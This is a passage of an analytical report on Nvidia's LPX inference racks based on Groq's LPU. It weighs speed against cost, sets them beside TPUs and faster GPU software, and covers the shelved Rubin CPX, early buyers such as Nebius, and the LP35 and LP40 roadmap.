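Most of the benefit comes from the increase to 400 tokens a second. Beyond that, the tests take up most of the time, so generating tokens faster saves little. A voice assistant or an agent that spends little time on tools would gain more from the highest speeds.

In an interview reported by 张 (Zhang) in *Groq CEO谈“芯片架构”*, Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, said that GPUs with large batches give the lowest cost per token and that LPUs are more economical at high speeds. He expects providers to serve free users with GPUs alone and paying professionals with both chips, and to run decode entirely on LPUs only for the most demanding tasks. Ross works for Nvidia, so he has a reason to present the chips as complementary, but his account of the costs agrees with that of Patel and colleagues.

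### Faster software for GPUs

Providers can also get faster tokens from the GPUs they already have. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels. Each kernel takes time to start and stop, and has to write its unfinished results to HBM. This overhead hardly matters with a large batch, but it takes up most of the time with a single user. Conventional software runs GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, far more slowly than the GPUs' memory speed allows. Shan and colleagues calculate that a server with eight B200s has enough memory speed to run it at 3,047 tokens a second in 4-bit.

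A program called TileRT reduces the waste by compiling all of decode into one kernel, which stays on the GPU until the answer is complete. It plans most of the work in advance, as the LPU's compiler does, and overlaps calculation with communication. In tests by Shan and colleagues, eight B200s with TileRT ran a GLM-5 model at 340 tokens a second on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The previous record was 181, on a GB300 NVL72. On inputs of 1,000 tokens, TileRT reached 494.

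These results weaken Nvidia's claim of a 35-fold gain from LPX. If better software lets Blackwell run at close to 400 tokens a second, its throughput at that speed is higher than Nvidia's comparison suggests, and the gain from LPX is smaller. How much smaller is unknown, because the two-trillion-weight model in Nvidia's comparison is nearly three times the size of GLM-5 and would run more slowly.

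TileRT also sacrifices throughput for speed. A server can work on only one request at a time and processes 160 tokens a second per GPU, counting input and output. With conventional software, a GB300 processes 240 while giving each user 154 tokens a second. TileRT supports very few models because each new design requires substantial engineering work, but Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it to sell fast versions of their models. Other software, such as DSpark from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also speeds up inference on existing hardware.

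However, software can't make a GPU's memory faster. Even with no delays, eight B200s could read Gemma 4 31B, stored at one byte per weight, at most about 2,060 times a second. They would need at least speculative decoding to match LPX's 3,431 tokens a second. LPX therefore has a secure advantage at the highest speeds, but at a few hundred tokens a second it competes with software that needs no new hardware.

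### Uncertain demand

Some customers clearly will pay for speed, since AI companies now sell "fast modes" at higher prices, as Shan and colleagues point out. But the size of the market is unknown, and misjudging it would cost a buyer of LPX more than a buyer of GPUs. A provider can move GPUs between fast and slow work within hours by changing the software, while changing the proportion of LPX racks takes months of moving equipment and cables. If demand for fast tokens is lower than expected, the racks will be idle, and if it is higher, the provider will have to turn away its best-paying customers.

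Huang's own example raises doubts about the top price. He imagined a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million and suggested that a research team would hardly notice the expense. It comes to $7,500 a day, or nearly $1.9 million over 250 working days, which is far more than most companies pay a researcher. A few companies might pay that for urgent work, but it is hard to see many paying it every day.

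More Than Moore complains that chief executives talk about how many tokens their systems generate but seldom about what those tokens are worth. It does expect some companies to pay $100 or more per million tokens for generating code. Jon Peddie Research thinks running costs, the range of supported models and how busy customers keep the racks are bigger tests for LPX than its speed. Nvidia named the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt LPX in August, so there is little evidence from paying users so far.

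### What this means for the TPU

LPX does not reduce the TPU's main advantage, which is its low cost per token when many users share each chip. A provider that mainly serves free users would gain nothing by adding LPX to its GPUs.

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's response to the TPU at ordinary speeds. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball found that, when running DeepSeek R1, it delivered five times as much output per dollar as the GB200.

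LPX instead competes with TPUs on how quickly each user gets a response, where Ironwood has little cost advantage. Ibarra and colleagues compared the chips' costs at the same total response time. Ironwood was only 8% cheaper than the B200 at a median of 20 seconds, and the B200 was cheaper at around 30. A provider that wants several hundred tokens a second for each user now has a reason to stay with Nvidia, if its customers will pay for the extra racks. Google's chip for quick responses, the TPU 8i, was not yet generally available in mid-November.

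## How far has Nvidia moved toward inference-only hardware?

Nvidia was planning specialised inference chips before it licensed Groq's technology. It announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill, in September 2025, three months before the Groq deal and five months before the UBS note. It has since put that chip aside to concentrate on LPX, which handles decode.

### Rubin CPX, the prefill chip

Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but not especially fast memory, so the HBM on a Rubin GPU is faster than prefill requires. Nvidia planned to give CPX 128 GB of GDDR7 instead, which 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* describes as cheaper and more available. The reference page *Rubin CPX* lists a peak of 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about 60% of a Rubin GPU's peak, and a release date at the end of 2026.

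GDDR7 would be fast enough for this. At its peak speed, CPX would take about 19 milliseconds to do the 560 trillion operations that Llama 3 70B needs for a 4,000-token document. In that time the chip has to read the weights once, which is 35 GB if they are 4-bit numbers. That requires memory running at 1.9 TB a second, a tenth of the speed of Rubin's HBM. Longer inputs would need less bandwidth, because the chip would do more arithmetic for each read of the weights.

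In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* reported that Jensen Huang had left CPX out of his keynote. The *Rubin CPX* page treats the chip as cancelled, while Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, describes it as delayed, perhaps until Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028.

The best evidence is an answer Nvidia's Ian Buck gave in a press session, which Tom's Hardware transcribed in *GTC 2026* (2026). Buck said Nvidia had "pulled CPX" to focus on decode with the LPU that year. He called CPX "still a good idea" and said Nvidia would think about it more for the next generation. He gave no date, so Nvidia has postponed CPX indefinitely. It may never appear, since companies often describe cancelled products as delayed.

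LPX replaced CPX in Nvidia's 2026 product line, but it does a different job. Buck said that CPX would have lowered the cost of prefill, but that GPUs handle prefill well enough for now because a provider can shorten the wait for the first token by adding a few more of them. The LPU speeds up every token after the first. Nvidia had limited engineering time and prioritized faster answers over cheaper ones.

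### LPX reaches its first buyers

Nvidia launched LPX in March and promised the rack for the second half of the year, according to CRN. On 24 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that LPX was in full production and that Nebius would be the first cloud company to adopt it. Nebius plans to add the racks to Token Factory, its service for running models, where developers could use them without changing their software.

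The second named buyer is Groq, which licensed its designs to Nvidia and now plans to buy the resulting racks for its own cloud service. Groq is working with the computer maker Dell to install them alongside Vera Rubin racks, but it had no LPX capacity online when it announced the plan. In September, Groq was still raising money to rebuild, so it is unlikely to be a very large customer soon.

Two days after the production announcement, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that she expected the company to ship LPX in volume to early adopters, starting with Nebius, before the quarter ended on 25 October. She didn't say how many racks Nvidia would ship.

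One of the three headline points in Nvidia's results for that quarter is that Vera Rubin has shipped, but none mentions LPX. This suggests that LPX made little difference to the quarter's sales, but it is poor evidence of a delay, since three points leave out most of what Nvidia sells. "Full production" isn't evidence of deliveries, because it describes the factory's output, not what customers have installed.

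Nvidia did not name OpenAI as an LPX buyer in the August announcements, although The Wall Street Journal had reported that it would be among the first customers. Kress told investors that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. She did not break them down by product, so they may include LPX.

### How large could LPX become?

On the August call, an analyst asked how LPX would affect Nvidia's share of the inference market. Huang described the Groq racks as something a company could "bolt on" if it wanted to sell very fast tokens at high prices. He said their throughput would be much lower and their cost per token higher, and that "the vast majority of the world's data centers" would use only Vera Rubin NVL72.

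That fits his March advice to add LPX to about a quarter of a data centre that does a lot of coding or similar work. If one data centre in ten met that description, LPX would be used alongside GPUs in only 2.5% of total capacity.

Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked on the same call how much of Nvidia's expected growth would come from Groq, CPUs and other products. Huang broke the growth down by type of customer and gave no figure for LPX. Kress, by contrast, forecast that Vera Rubin would make up about 20% of data-centre revenue in its first quarter and put demand for Nvidia's server CPUs at about $20 billion. Vera Rubin later brought in $20 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

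LPX could pay for the Groq deal while remaining a small part of Nvidia's business. That would take $23 billion of LPX sales. If LPX supplied 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or about $1.1 billion a quarter, Nvidia would need more than five years to reach that total. At 5%, it would need about a year.

Large customers are also still ordering Nvidia's GPUs. Kress said every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and system maker had already ordered Vera Rubin. Amazon, which designs its own Trainium accelerators, agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

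### LP35 and LP40

Nvidia plans a new LPU for each of its upcoming GPU generations. The table combines Patel and colleagues' roadmap with dates from Kerravala and 3DTested.

| Chip | GPU generation | Manufacturer | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP30 | Vera Rubin, 2026 | Samsung, 4 nm | – |
| LP35 | Rubin Ultra, 2027 | Samsung, 4 nm | 4-bit numbers |
| LP40 | Feynman, 2028 | TSMC, 3 nm | NVLink connections to other chips |

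LP35 is a minor revision, but storing weights as 4-bit numbers would ease the LPU's memory shortage. DeepSeek R1's feed-forward weights, which now need six LPX racks, would fit in three if LP35 has as much SRAM as LP30. A provider would then have to buy half as many LPX racks before it could serve its first user.

Nvidia has been optimistic about the size of that first purchase. Buck said that two LPX racks and one Vera Rubin rack could run a trillion-weight model at 1,000 tokens a second, while LPX alone would need dozens of racks. But two LPX racks hold only 256 GB, about a quarter of such a model at one byte per weight. Either the GPUs hold most of the weights, or Buck was describing a ratio, which would mean eight LPX racks and four GPU racks for a model this size. He also mentioned ratios of one to one, one to two and perhaps one to four.

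LP40 is a larger change. It adds NVLink, the fast connection that joins the GPUs inside an Nvidia rack. LP30 doesn't have NVLink because Nvidia licensed a nearly finished design, and Buck's team could make only a few late changes. A direct NVLink connection could shorten the path data takes between LPUs and GPUs, which now runs through FPGAs and Ethernet.

Patel and colleagues also describe a plan to stack ordinary memory chips on top of the LP40. The stacked memory would be slightly slower than SRAM but hold much more, so larger models could fit on fewer chips. They expect LP40 to be the first LPU that Nvidia designs closely together with a GPU.

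Huang won't oversee that work. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive. Kerravala thinks the company has shown it can carry out its existing plans without him, but hasn't shown who will choose the next ones. LP40 is two years away, so a new chief executive will have time to change it.

### New GPUs every year

LPX serves a small group of customers, so Nvidia relies mainly on other methods to compete with custom chips. The most important is releasing a new GPU generation or major revision every year. A company that designs its own accelerator has to compete with the GPUs Nvidia will be selling when its chip is ready. Ironwood, for example, caught up with the GB200 on cost per token only after Nvidia had moved on to the GB300.

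Nvidia charges more for each generation. Kress put its potential revenue from a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, although the last figure covers more products, including LPUs. That is a 60% increase from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, but Vera Rubin produced 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 in Ibarra, Shan and Nishball's comparison. On those figures, a customer would pay Nvidia about 70% less per token.

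Nvidia also plans to connect more GPUs directly in later systems. Its Rubin Ultra rack would have 144 GPUs, twice as many as today's racks, and a Feynman system would join 1,152 across eight racks, matching the largest direct network of Google's TPU 8i. Buck acknowledged that current models don't benefit from such large groups, but he expects future ones to, so Nvidia is partly betting on how developers will design them.

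Kress told investors in August that Nvidia's price increases would take effect in the quarter starting in February 2027. She still expected the gross margin to fall to 72–73% for that financial year, because memory had become much more expensive. The lower margin is probably not a sign of pressure from TPUs, since a company that was losing orders to cheaper chips would be unlikely to raise its prices.

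### NVLink Fusion

Nvidia also sells technology to companies that want to use their own chips. NVLink Fusion consists of a circuit design and a small companion chip, or chiplet, that let another company's processor communicate over NVLink. Nvidia offers it for CPUs and custom accelerators, along with its rack designs, cooling, switches and management software.

A cloud company could then build one kind of rack and decide later how many to fill with GPUs and how many with its own accelerators. If its chip arrived late, it could install GPUs in the meantime. Nvidia would lose some GPU sales to the custom chip but still profit from the equipment around it.

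The programme is less useful against the TPU itself, because Google has its own racks and optical network and so has little reason to pay for Nvidia's. A company designing its first accelerator has more to gain from the programme. In March, Buck named Intel as one of several partners and said that building NVLink into another company's processor takes time.

### Investments in AI labs

Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs by August, according to Kress. It has also partnered with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Separately, it supports the credit of labs that can't borrow enough themselves. Kress expected labs that rely on this kind of help to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year.

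Vivek Arya of BofA Securities asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in companies designing competing chips, such as OpenAI with its Jalapeno chip. Huang replied that many custom chips do only inference, for one cloud or one service, while labs can use Nvidia's systems for every stage of a model's life and in any cloud. He was confident that the labs would remain customers for a long time.

OpenAI's plans give him some support. Its existing and planned Nvidia computing totals 12 gigawatts, more than twice the 5 gigawatts or so it intends to install of Jalapeno and its successor. But Nvidia's money helped secure those commitments, so they don't prove that OpenAI would have chosen the same mix on cost alone. Financing also doesn't tie a lab to one supplier, since OpenAI reportedly plans to buy TPUs as well.

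Kress acknowledged that some people would call the arrangement circular, because Nvidia finances companies that then buy its chips. She argued that Nvidia could move the hardware to other customers if a lab failed. That argument is convincing while chips are scarce, but it would be less so in a downturn, when many customers might want less computing at once.

### Is Nvidia shifting from GPUs to inference chips?

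Nvidia's GPUs already handled both training and inference before LPX, and the tests that compare Nvidia with TPUs on cost per token all use GPUs. LPX is therefore not a shift from GPUs for training to processors for inference.

The systems that Nebius and Groq plan to install also still include the GPUs. Buck said that running a large model with long inputs on LPX alone would take too many chips to be economical, so a customer that adds LPX for such a model is likely to buy GPUs too.

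Most inference doesn't need LPX. Buck said that the bulk of the market is ordinary and reasoning chatbots, recommendation systems, deep research and work that can run offline, and that Vera Rubin could serve all of it. He saw LPX as useful for a further tier, in which agents exchange very long inputs at about 1,000 tokens a second.

Nvidia has still changed its approach, as Holger Mueller of Constellation Research observed in February. CPX shows that the change had begun at least five months earlier, but it was still a GPU that Nvidia had designed. With the LPU, Nvidia adopted Groq's architecture, merged Groq's software team with its Dynamo team, and included the chip in its plans for the next two generations. Nvidia is unlikely to have done all that for a single experimental product.

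How far Nvidia moves toward inference-only hardware will depend partly on how much customers value the flexibility of its GPUs. Huang told investors that a gigawatt data centre now costs about $60 billion, and that customers can justify the expense because the same GPUs can train a model one month and serve it the next. An LPX rack can't be used for training, so its owner has fewer ways to keep it busy if demand for fast tokens falls. That gives a cautious customer a good reason to order GPUs first and add LPX only after finding people who will pay for the speed.
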